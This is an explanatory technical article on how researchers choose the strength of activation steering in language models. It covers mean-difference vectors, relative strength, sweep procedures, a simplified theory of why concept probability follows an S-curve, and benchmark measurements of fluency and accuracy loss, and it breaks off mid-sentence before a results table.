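# Choosing the strength of activation steering without damaging a language model

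## What is steering strength, and how is it usually chosen?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's internal state, and the output shifts towards some behaviour, such as flattering the user or refusing requests. The steering strength is the number that multiplies the vector before the addition. A strength that is too small has no visible effect, and one that is too large makes the model produce nonsense. Researchers have proposed many ways to find the vector's direction, but they understand far less about how strongly to apply it, as Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) remark in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. In practice, most researchers try a list of strengths and keep the one whose output scores best.

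### The update

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, splits the name Eiffel into "E", "iff" and "el". For each token the model holds a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, and passes it through a stack of layers. Every layer computes something from the hidden states it receives and adds the result to h. The version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, and its hidden states have 4,096 entries. After the last layer the model converts the hidden state of the latest token into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

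p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

These are the next-token probabilities. The model draws a token from them, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

To build a steering vector, a researcher collects two sets of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Taimeskhanov and colleagues illustrate this with code safety: one set of safe prompts, one of malicious ones. The researcher runs both sets through the model, records the hidden states at one chosen layer, averages each set and subtracts:

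v = (average h with the behaviour) − (average h without it)

This is the mean difference, and it cancels out whatever the two sets have in common. The best-known version, Contrastive Activation Addition, uses matched pairs, in which the same question appears once with an answer that shows the behaviour and once with one that does not. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 900 such pairs.

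Steering then replaces the hidden state at that layer:

h ← h + αv

Here α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour. All later layers work from the altered state. In the standard procedure, as *VIAS* (2026) describes it, the addition is repeated at every token the model generates and the weights stay unchanged, so steering takes much less compute than fine-tuning.

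If the two sets of texts also differ in topic or length, v contains that difference too, and α multiplies it along with the rest. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by drawing about 90% of the examples from one topic. The score of a steering vector made from simple averages fell from 0.565 to 0.306, on a scale that runs to 2.

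### Why α means nothing on its own

The effect of adding αv depends on the lengths of v and h. The length, or norm, of h is written ‖h‖ and is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Hidden states get longer from layer to layer because each layer adds to what is already there. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, measured roughly linear growth in Llama 3.1 8B, with a norm about equal to the layer number. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports exponential growth in all the models it covers, at rates that differ even within one model family.

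The same α can produce a large relative change in one model's hidden state and a small one in another's. With a steering vector of length one and α = 7.5, the added vector is about half as long as the hidden state at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, where ‖h‖ is about 15. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a Qwen model that handles both images and text, reports hidden-state norms of about 244 to 391 at layers 22 to 24. The same added vector is 2.5% as long as a hidden state of length 300, and α would have to be 150 to make it half as long.

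A fairer unit is the relative strength, the length of the push as a fraction of the length of the hidden state:

η = ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖

In this unit the update becomes h + η‖h‖v̂, where v̂ is the steering vector rescaled to length one and η is the strength, which some papers write as α. Xenos and colleagues use each token's own norm, while Raj divides by the average norm of the layer. The choice usually makes little difference because norms within a layer vary little. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), their standard deviation from the fourth layer on is at most 8.5% of their mean in the four main models and 14.6% across all eight. Gemma, Google's family of open models, is an exception, with a much wider spread across most layers according to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026). The same paper found that classifiers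 that detect a concept from hidden states did almost equally well after every state was rescaled to length one, and hardly better than chance using length alone, which is a reason to treat length as mere scale.

Ignoring the unit can produce false findings. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with the same raw coefficient, and larger models seemed easier to steer. But the steering vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the hidden state's norm, with no clear relation to model size, so the relative strength differed between models. When they used relative strengths and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero. Correcting how they measured the effect also removed the trend, so the unit was not the only cause.

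Relative strength makes two settings comparable, but it doesn't determine which value is right. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, the mean-difference vectors have lengths of 33 to 59, about a seventh of the hidden state's norm. A push with η = 1 would therefore go roughly seven times as far as the contrast in the data. The study avoids that scale because degenerate output was expected.

### What there is to measure

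Choosing a strength requires at least one measure of the behaviour and one of the damage. Researchers usually measure the behaviour with a judge model, a second language model that grades the output. In *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the judge gives each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2. The concept score measures how well the answer incorporates the concept, the instruction score whether it is relevant to the request, and the fluency score how well it reads.

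Judges are imperfect, and they are weak at grading fluency. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people grade 296 answers on nearly the same scale as their judge. The people and the judge ranked the five methods in the same order. On individual answers, the rank correlation between their grades was 0.55 for concept and for relevance, but only 0.19 for fluency. People gave 77% of the answers full marks for fluency, while the judge gave 59% of them a 1. A sweep with such a strict judge will probably lead to weaker steering than human readers would have tolerated.

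The other measures of damage need no judge. Cross-entropy is the average surprise of the model at real text:

CE = −(1/n) Σ log p(token i)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the surprises are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 and their average is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, in this case 4, which means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. Louapre uses a relative of cross-entropy that goes the other way: the surprise of the unsteered model at text that the steered model wrote. A very low value suggests that steering has done nothing, and a very high one suggests gibberish.

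KL divergence compares the steered and unsteered models directly, on the same prompt:

KL = Σ_i p₀(i) log( p₀(i) / p_α(i) )

with p₀ the unsteered next-token probabilities and p_α the steered ones. It is zero when the two agree and has no upper limit. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and steering moves their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each. The divergence is then 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). KL divergence needs no reference text, which makes it cheap, but it counts wanted and unwanted changes alike.

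None of this measures whether the model has retained its knowledge, so researchers also use tests such as MMLU, a large set of four-option multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Guessing gives about 25% accuracy. They measure the damage from steering as the drop in accuracy from the unsteered model.

### The sweep

In a manual sweep, the researcher chooses a list of strengths to try, called a grid, and a set of prompts. They generate an answer to each prompt at each strength, grade the answers and keep the strength with the best average grade. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths on ten everyday instructions for each concept. They use five instructions to choose the strength and the other five to test it, because testing it on the same answers used to choose it would make it look better than it is. Each concept therefore requires 140 answers and, at three grades per answer,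 420 grades. Testing one method at a single layer on all 500 concepts in the benchmark requires 210,000 grades.

Three grades have to become one number before anyone can pick a maximum. The plain average is a bad choice. An unsteered model typically gets 0 for the concept and 2 for each of the others, an average of 1.33, and a steered answer that earns 2, 1 and 1 has exactly the same average. AxBench uses the harmonic mean instead:

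H = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

For grades of 2, 1 and 1, this gives 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. If any grade is 0, H is set to 0, so the unsteered answer scores 0 instead of 1.33. Because each grade is 0, 1 or 2, a single answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2.

Other sweeps differ in the grid, in the unit of strength and in the rule for choosing.

| Sweep | Strengths tried | Length of the push at strength 1 | Rule for choosing |
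|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 14 factors | the concept's largest activation in the evaluation data | highest harmonic mean |
| Raj | −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 | average length of seven behaviour vectors at that layer | largest change in behaviour within a limit on lost accuracy |
| Xenos and colleagues, on AxBench concepts | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | norm of the token's hidden state | highest harmonic mean |
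| Louapre | 0 to 14 | 1 | highest harmonic mean |

A strength of 1 means something different in every row. The rules for choosing a strength also differ. The harmonic mean allows a higher concept score to offset some loss of fluency, whereas Raj limits that loss and chooses the strength with the largest effect within the limit.

The layer must also be chosen, which multiplies the work. Raj first tries every layer at α = −1 and α = 1, then runs the nine-value grid at each of nine layers around the best one. After that, Raj tests the model's ability at each strength, for each behaviour, on 4,418 questions from MMLU and two other benchmarks.

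With ordinary mean-difference vectors, the best strength for one concept does not carry over to the next. Xenos and colleagues list the relative strength they chose for each of 50 AxBench concepts, and on Llama 3.1 8B the choices run from 0.1 to 1. The best value also differs between models. For the concept "code structure and syntax", it was 1 on Llama, 0.1 on Qwen3-8B and 0.7 on Gemma-2-9B. Some of the spread is probably meaningless, because 16 of the 50 choices on Llama are 0.1, the smallest step above zero, which may only mean that no strength worked. Their own method removes from each vector the variation that its concept shares with other concepts. This seems to make the strength easier to guess, since 41 of the 50 choices on Llama then fall between 0.5 and 0.8.

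### The Eiffel Tower Llama

One published sweep of steering strengths shows how narrow the useful range can be. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic put online a version of its model Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge at every opportunity. *Golden Gate Claude* relied on features, which are directions in the model's internal state that respond to a particular concept. Louapre tried to reproduce the effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge.

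The steering vector in this case comes from a sparse autoencoder rather than a mean difference. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People label these directions by looking at the texts that activate them. At layer 15, Louapre found one clear Eiffel Tower direction, feature 21576. The update is the same as before, with v of length one.

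Anthropic reported strengths of 5 to 10 times the largest activation seen in the data. For feature 21576 that largest activation is 4.77, which would put α between about 25 and 50. On Llama, α above 20 almost always produced gibberish. Louapre instead used the norm of the hidden state as a guide. The added vector should not be longer than the hidden state, which at layer 15 means α below about 15.

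The sweep used 50 prompts, answers of up to 256 tokens and strengths from 0 to 14. Below 5, the model behaved as if it were not being steered. Between 5 and 10, the concept score rose while the instruction and fluency scores fell, with a rather abrupt change around 7 to 9. Above 10, the model stopped mentioning the Eiffel Tower and repeated "E E E E", the first piece of the name. The harmonic mean peaked at α = 8.5, a relative strength of about 0.57, but the curve was too noisy to locate the peak precisely.

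Even within this window, the effect of a given strength depended on the prompt. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at α = 8 and broke down into repetition at α = 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 but clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

Louapre then tested α = 8.5, the best strength found in the sweep, on 400 other prompts. The average scores were 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those three averages is 1.0, but the harmonic mean calculated for each answer separately averaged only 0.44. An answer's harmonic mean is zero if any of its grades is zero and at least 1 otherwise, so at least 56% of the answers got a zero on at least one grade. An unsteered model simply instructed to mention the Eiffel Tower in every reply scored 1.67.

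Part of the trouble may lie in the direction v, and a better choice of α helps only if v is good. Features from sparse autoencoders did badly in AxBench too, averaging 0.17 against 0.89 for prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later came close to the results of a standard fine-tuning method by using labelled data to select the features.

### Can a rule do the choosing?

The search can be done with less computation. In Louapre's data, the share of repeated three-word sequences had a correlation of −0.9 with both the fluency and the instruction score, so counting repetitions can replace many of the judge's grades. When steering up to eight features at once, Louapre replaced the grid, which had become unmanageable, with an optimizer that uses the results so far to propose the next strengths to try. Both approaches still require the model to generate text at one strength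 after another.

Choosing the strength from statistics of the data used to build the vector would take very little compute. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) looked for such a rule across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with strengths from 1 to 20. The separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how strongly the model expressed the trait (r = −0.045), and they conclude that such statistics cannot be used to choose a strength in advance. The test is less decisive than this conclusion implies, because it compares separation with the trait score rather than with the best strength.

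Mathematicians have faced a similar choice for decades in inverse problems, where one reconstructs an unknown cause from noisy measurements. A single number sets how strongly to constrain the solution, such as the weight on the penalty in Tikhonov regularization. The L-curve, generalized cross-validation and the discrepancy principle are rules for choosing this number from the data. Steering strength is also a single number, and it trades an intended effect against damage. Can a rule of this kind replace the sweep, or at least shorten it?

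## How do a model's predictions change as the strength rises?

Any rule for choosing α depends on how the behaviour and the damage change as α grows. The first descriptions of these changes came from fitting curves to measurements. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) steered four language models towards concepts such as humour and truthfulness. The share of outputs showing the concept followed a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, while cross-entropy rose with the square of α. They attributed the flattening to saturation, since more steering cannot change the share once every output shows the concept or none does. They based the square law on the measurements alone. Taimeskhanov and colleagues later derived both patterns from a simplified language model, and their derivation also indicates where each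 should stop holding.

### The simplified model

In the simplified model, a concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. One example has nine tokens: three lowercase letters, three uppercase letters and three Greek letters. A context, meaning the text so far, contains tokens of a single concept, such as "aab" or "ABB". The next token can come from any concept. The probability of a token z has only two possible values, a higher one after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all others.

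The network is just as simple. Each context has its own hidden state h, which training can set to any value, and a matrix W converts h into the scores that enter the softmax, with no layers in between and no normalization. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that training is perfect, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training data. This assumption is harmless on a small dataset of this kind, since ordinary training reached a loss of 1.3318 when the lowest possible was 1.3317.

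The steering vector is the mean difference between contexts that belong to the target concept and an equal number that do not. The theory's central quantity compares how probable a token is after the two kinds of context. They call it the log-odds:

M(z) = (average of log p(z) after contexts with the concept) − (average of log p(z) after contexts without it)

Suppose a lowercase context gives lowercase tokens a total probability of 0.7 and each of the other two sets 0.15, and uppercase and Greek contexts favor their own tokens in the same way. Each lowercase letter then has probability 0.233 after a lowercase context and 0.05 after any other. With lowercase as the target and uppercase contexts as the contrast, M is log(0.233/0.05) = 1.54 for lowercase letters, −1.54 for uppercase letters and 0 for Greek ones. M is always positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all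 other tokens.

### Why most tokens rise and then fall

Steering changes the scores from Wh to W(h + αv), which is Wh + αWv. Because v is a difference between average hidden states, Wv is the same difference between average scores. A token's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that all tokens share, so Wv equals M plus a constant. The softmax ignores such constants, which leaves a simple formula for the steered probabilities:

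p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / D(α), where D(α) = Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)) and then divides by D(α), so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

In the alphabet example, α = 1 multiplies the lowercase probabilities by 4.67 and divides the uppercase ones by the same factor, so after "ABB" the model predicts what it would normally predict after "aab". At α = 0.5, the probability of the Greek letters rises from 0.15 to 0.19, although the vector does not act on them directly. It rises because the uppercase letters lose more probability than the lowercase letters gain. By α = 1 it is back at 0.15.

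The slope of the formula explains this detour. As α increases, a token's probability changes at the rate

p_α(z) × (M(z) − mean of M),

where the mean is taken over the steered probabilities. A token gains as long as its M is above the mean. But steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with a high M, so the mean itself climbs, from the lowest M in the vocabulary at very negative α to the highest at very positive α. Sooner or later it overtakes every token except those with the highest M. A token in the middle therefore rises to a single peak and then falls. Tokens of the target concept have a higher M than the rest, so they peak later.

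For example, suppose three tokens have unsteered probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and log-odds of 2, 1 and −1, so the first two belong to the target concept.

| α | First token (M = 2) | Second token (M = 1) | Third token (M = −1) | Target concept in total | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.0079 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
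| 2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 2.18 |

The second token, which belongs to the concept the user wants, peaks at a probability of 0.37 at α = 0.54, but by α = 2 its probability has fallen to just over half its original value. Strong steering thus suppresses most of the words for a concept in favour of one or a few, much as the Eiffel Tower Llama ended up repeating only the first piece of the name.

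The peak also depends on the prompt, because the mean of M starts from a different value after each one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues take this as a reason to adapt α to the prompt.

### Why the concept follows an S-shape

The probabilities of individual tokens rise and fall as α increases, but the total probability F of the target concept's tokens only rises. By the reweighting formula, log(F/(1 − F)) changes at a rate equal to the average M among target tokens minus the average M among all other tokens. The first average is always positive and the second is never positive, so the rate is positive at every α.

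If the rate were constant, F would follow a logistic curve exactly, which is the same as von Rütte and colleagues' hyperbolic tangent up to scaling. But the rate is only roughly constant. In the three-token example, it rises from 2.4 towards 3 as the first token becomes much more likely than the second, so the curve is a slightly distorted S. The target concept has a probability of 0.09, 0.50, 0.93 and 0.995 at α = −1, 0, 1 and 2, respectively.

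If a concept's tokens all have a lower M than the rest of the vocabulary, its probability falls steadily as the strength rises. If a concept contains neither the highest nor the lowest M, the paper's theorem shows its probability going to zero at both extremes of strength. The paper's text contradicts the theorem by describing the probability as returning to its unsteered value.

### What steering costs near zero

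In this model the rise in cross-entropy has a direct interpretation. Because of perfect training, the text that the model is tested on follows the unsteered probabilities p. The extra surprise caused by steering, after one context, is therefore

Σ p(z) log( p(z) / p_α(z) ),

which is the KL divergence from the unsteered to the steered model. A limit on the divergence is then also a limit on the loss. Inserting the formula for p_α turns this sum into

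log D(α) − α × (mean of M at α = 0).

For small α, log D(α) is approximately α times the mean of M plus α²/2 times its variance. The two terms with the mean cancel, which leaves

rise in cross-entropy ≈ ½ Var(M) α².

Over many contexts, the formula uses the average variance, weighted by how often each context occurs. In the example, M has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 1.56, so the formula predicts 0.0078 at α = 0.1, where the exact value is 0.0079. The formula is less accurate at larger α. It predicts 0.78 at α = 1, where the exact value is 0.71, and 3.12 at α = 2, where the exact value is 2.18.

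At low strengths, the benefit of steering grows faster than the damage, because only the benefit has a linear term. Increasing α from 0 to 0.1 raises the target concept from 0.50 to 0.56 and does 0.0079 nats of damage. Increasing it to 1 gives about seven times the gain but ninety times the damage. If real models behave like this, weak steering does little damage for what it achieves, and choosing a strength only becomes difficult at larger α.

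### Very large strengths

In the simplified model, the loss grows without limit as α increases. In the three-token example, it eventually grows by 1.8 nats per unit of α. A real language model behaves differently because it normalizes its hidden states, rescaling them to a standard length.

Suppose that steering happens at some middle layer. Every later layer normalizes its input before computing anything, so what it adds to the hidden state stays bounded however large α is. The final hidden state is

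h + αv + R(α),

where h is the hidden state at the steered layer and R(α) is the sum of everything that later layers add. Only the middle term grows without limit. The model normalizes once more before it computes the scores, and this last step discards the length and keeps the direction, which by now is almost exactly that of v. The scores therefore approach W applied to the normalized steering vector, and the prompt no longer has any influence on them. A model that makes the same prediction after every text has a fixed average surprise, so cross-entropy levels off.

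How quickly the prompt's influence fades depends on the length of the added vector, αv, relative to the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state has length 15, as at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the steering vector v has length one and is at right angles to it. At α = 8.5, the best strength for the Eiffel Tower, the cosine between the steered state and v is 0.49, so most of the direction still comes from the prompt. The cosine rises to 0.71 at α = 15 and 0.995 at α = 150.

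### Tests on real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They used twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy, mathematics and medicine. For each concept, a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote 500 texts that expressed it. They contrasted these with 500 texts that either expressed the opposite or were generated from an empty prompt by the model to be steered. Ten texts on each side were enough to reproduce the main patterns.

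The theory predicted the behavior of single tokens well. The team took the eight most probable tokens at α = 200, a strength far beyond practical use, and traced their probabilities back to α = 0. As α increased, most of the probabilities rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. With steering at middle and late layers, these tokens were mostly words related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy or "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for medicine. At early layers they were often unrelated to it. The theory's more specific prediction, that the tokens with the highest M dominate at large α, held only for steering at the last layer, where the scores are close to a linear function of the steered state, as the theory assumes. At a middle layer, where people usually steer, M does not identify the dominant tokens.

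The evidence for the S-shape is weaker. At each strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, and a judge model decided whether the concept was present. They told the judge to accept any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense, so the curves measure the concept's presence regardless of the text's quality. Most curves were S-shaped, but the appendix calls the prediction only "partially verified". The curves were erratic at early layers and less regular on Llama 2, and the curve for lying was messier than the one for joy. Sometimes, over a range of strengths, punctuation became the most probable token and the concept disappeared from the output.

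The judge caused another failure. Steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil produced a curve that rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter prompt with examples of what not to count removed most of that rise. Someone running a sweep with a lenient judge could mistake such a bump for a good setting at low strength.

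Independent work supports the S-shape and suggests that it holds more widely than this theory would imply. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards traits such as narcissism and asked it whether it would make certain statements. The log-odds of an answer that matched the trait grew linearly with the strength, but only up to strengths of about 3 in either direction for some traits and 1.5 for others. The matching answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. The simplified model allows only a fixed boost to one of these tokens, which would have raised the log-odds of the matching answer for one half of the statements and lowered them for the other. The S-shape therefore held even though the later layers must have converted the trait into the right answer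 for each statement.

Bigelow and colleagues also found that examples of the trait in the prompt shift the same log-odds. A strength that has little effect after a neutral prompt can therefore make the model show the trait when the prompt already favors it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the damage as cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. In every model, cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero strength and levelled off at large strengths in both directions. The square law of von Rütte and colleagues therefore does not extend to large strengths. They fitted it only to points with a perplexity below 2,000, and the theorem supports it only near zero. In a test of steering towards evil, accuracy on MMLU also fell as the strength grew.

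Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found matching curves with a different measure. For each question, they computed the probabilities of two complete, prepared answers, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite. On Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the log-odds between the two answers grew linearly at small strengths, then bent and flattened. The combined probability of the two answers, their measure of general competence, was highest near zero strength, then declined and stabilized. Scaling fine-tuned weight changes up and down produced the same pattern.

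One proposed explanation is that strong steering pushes hidden states out of the region the model learned to handle in training. A formula based on this idea fits the curves closely, with R² mostly above 0.95. But the formula has up to nine adjustable constants, so a close fit is weak evidence for the explanation, and normalization alone would also make the curves flatten. Neither explanation predicts where the decline begins, which is more useful to know and has to be measured.

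### Does steering always cost something?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance", but the mathematics supports this only if the model is perfectly trained. Otherwise, the linear term in the cross-entropy no longer cancels. Its coefficient is the mean of M under the model's predictions minus the mean of M in the actual text. If the model gives too little probability to tokens with a high M, the coefficient is negative, and a little steering improves the predictions.

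Suppose that in the example the three tokens occur with frequencies of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, while the model still predicts 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Steering at α = 0.1 then lowers the cross-entropy by 0.007 nats, but the gain is gone by α = 0.2. The true minimum is therefore slightly above zero. A dip this small would be hard to see on a plot that runs to strengths where the loss levels off, so the measured U-shapes don't rule out such a minimum.

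No real model is perfectly trained, and chat models have had further training that deliberately moves them away from the statistics of web text. A vector that undoes part of that training could lower the loss on web text. A lower loss isn't necessarily better, because cross-entropy only measures how well the model predicts a given body of text. Someone who steers a model towards safe code wants it to depart from what it learned, so some of the measured increase in loss comes from the change they wanted.

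The claim that steering worsens a model's predictions is better supported for strong steering. The quadratic term eventually outweighs any small linear gain, and at very high strengths the model's predictions no longer depend on the prompt. The theory doesn't establish that the best strength for prediction is exactly zero.

The other assumptions restrict what can be calculated but don't change the direction of the effect. Real texts mix concepts, and a concept like honesty doesn't correspond to a list of words. The theorems also cover only one prediction at a time. When a model generates text, each odd token becomes part of the context for the next, so errors can build up in a way that loss on existing web text doesn't measure.

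### A selection procedure in two steps

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest using these results to narrow the search for a strength, not to replace it. They would first find the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, which they describe as probability collecting on a few tokens or the output no longer depending on the prompt. They would then look below that strength for the one at which the concept is most present while some measure of quality, such as the rise in cross-entropy, stays within a chosen limit.

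Under their theorem, the concept's probability never falls as α increases, so the second step will always select the largest strength within the budget. The choice therefore depends entirely on the budget, and the theory doesn't give a value for it. The first step helps only if the budget is loose enough to include strengths that produce degenerate output. It also requires the user to set another threshold by defining "a few tokens".

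The procedure reduces the computation needed for the search. In the simplified model, the loss rises steadily with α on the positive side, and the measured curves mostly do the same until they level off. A user can therefore find the strength at which the loss reaches a chosen limit by repeatedly measuring the loss at the midpoint of the range and keeping the half that contains the answer. Eight measurements narrow a range from 0 to 15 down to a width of 0.06. Each requires only a pass over ordinary text, with no generated answers and no judge.

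The user still needs to check the effect on the concept at the strength found, because the S-shape doesn't always hold, and when it doesn't, a lower strength may work better. The user also has to decide how many nats of extra cross-entropy to accept, which is hard without knowing how a given rise affects the model's fluency and abilities.

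## How much fluency and ability does steering cost in practice?

A limit on cross-entropy is useful only if you know how a given rise affects the model's writing and knowledge. Published estimates of the damage vary widely, in large part because researchers steered at different strengths and gave the models different tasks. Steered models often lose less than three percentage points of accuracy on multiple-choice tests. In open-ended writing, steering strong enough to notice can make them drift off topic, invent facts and eventually repeat words in loops.

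### SteerScope

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on one set of tests, SteerScope. Nineteen of the methods steer hidden states, two use prompts and two fine-tune the weights. The team tested them on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, with 500 target concepts, as in AxBench. They tried most of the steering methods at 14 strengths, which gives a curve of benefit against damage for each.

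They count eleven side effects. Two are the judge's grades for relevance and fluency, on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2. The other nine are accuracy on MMLU, on SuperGLUE (language understanding), on the easiest problems in MATH (competition mathematics) and on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), obedience to instructions that a program can check, two measures of social bias, and the rates at which the model complies with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones. To put them on one scale, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the width of its scale:

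d = (unsteered score − steered score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

If relevance falls from 2 to 1.6, d is 0.2. The sign is reversed for measures where a lower score is better. The composite side effect is the plain average of the eleven values.

The strongest competitor was a prompt, a short instruction that a second language model writes for each concept and that goes before the user's request. No activation method, at any strength, expressed the concepts more clearly than this prompt without a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, which learns a direction for every layer and varies the strength from token to token, raised the concept score by 1.30 on the 9B model, with a composite side effect of 0.12.

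Equal weights are arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked how often some other method had both a higher concept score and a smaller composite. When all sets were equally likely, this happened in less than 0.2% of draws on either model. When the sampling favoured sets that put nearly all the weight on a few measures, it happened in 11% of draws on the 2B model and 8% on the 9B model.

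This result doesn't establish that prompting beats steering, because steering can reach concept scores that the prompt doesn't, and a prompt has no strength setting to adjust. The team applied every single-layer method at layer 20, about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one. Another layer might have suited some methods better.

The table shows how the judge's grades changed for 50 of the concepts, with each method at the strength that had the best average harmonic mean. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

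| Model and method | Concept gain, English | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2B, mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 2B, A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 9B, prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 9B, mean difference | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
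| 9B, A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

On the 2B model, steering with the ordinary mean difference achieved a third of the prompt's effect and did far more damage than the prompt. Methods that learn their vector by gradient descent generally did better, probably because training optimizes the vector for its effect on the model's text.

Manual sweeps usually maximize the harmonic mean, which hides some of this damage. On the 2B model, A-PSR improved the harmonic mean more than the prompt did (0.95 versus 0.84), although its relevance loss was more than four times as large. The harmonic mean also leaves out the nine side effects other than relevance and fluency, so a sweep that maximizes it would miss them, and they seem to account for most of A-PSR's composite. On the 9B model, the composite of 0.12 is the average of eleven losses that add up to 1.32. If the grades in the table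 hold for all 500 concepts, relevance and fluency contribute about 0.15 of that total, so the other nine measures must have lost about 13% of their range on average.

Results for single abilities are less uniform. Yang and colleagues test MMLU by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, and MATH by having the model write out a solution. At their chosen strengths, some steering methods did better than the prompt on particular abilities, and the ranking of the methods changed from one measure to the next. The rankings agreed better on the 9B model. The team suspects that the 2B model fails many of the harder questions even without steering, so steering can't lower its scores on them much.

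Weak steering sometimes raised the 2B model's MMLU accuracy. When the team reversed the vector, the gain disappeared or accuracy fell below the unsteered level. Imperfect training would produce this pattern, because it adds a linear term to the curve relating damage to steering strength, and that term changes sign with the vector's direction.

### The same strength in other languages

Yang and colleagues chose each strength on English prompts and kept it for the other four languages. Steering the 2B model with the mean difference raised the concept score by 0.31 in English and by the same amount in the other languages, but relevance and fluency fell more than twice as much outside English. Of the 13 methods that worked well enough on this model to compare, 11 lost more relevance outside English and nine lost more fluency. The mean difference kept only 46% of its English gain in harmonic mean,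 while the prompt kept all of its own gain.

The loss was smaller on the 9B model, where the mean difference kept 88% of its gain. The same steering may do more harm to the smaller model because it is weaker in the other languages. The concept appeared as often as before, so measuring only the steered behaviour would have missed the damage. Someone who tunes the strength on English prompts can therefore underestimate the damage in other languages.

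### Small losses on multiple-choice tests

In 2024, Stickland and colleagues compared the damage from large steering strengths to the effect of halving pre-training compute. Later measurements suggest that no single comparison fits every case, because the damage depends on the steering strength and can be too small to detect.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) has the results that are easiest to interpret, because it sets the steering strength relative to the length of the hidden state. The researchers built mean-difference vectors for moral concerns such as care and fairness and gave 11 models the same 2,000 MMLU questions. Up to a relative strength of 0.2 in either direction, no model lost more than 2.25 percentage points, and nine of the 11 lost less than one. At 0.4, the largest loss was 5.2 points. The result for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct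 is uninformative because the model scored 26% without steering, about what guessing would give.

The largest loss occurred in the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, meaning the model before its chat training. Its accuracy changed with the relative strength η as follows:

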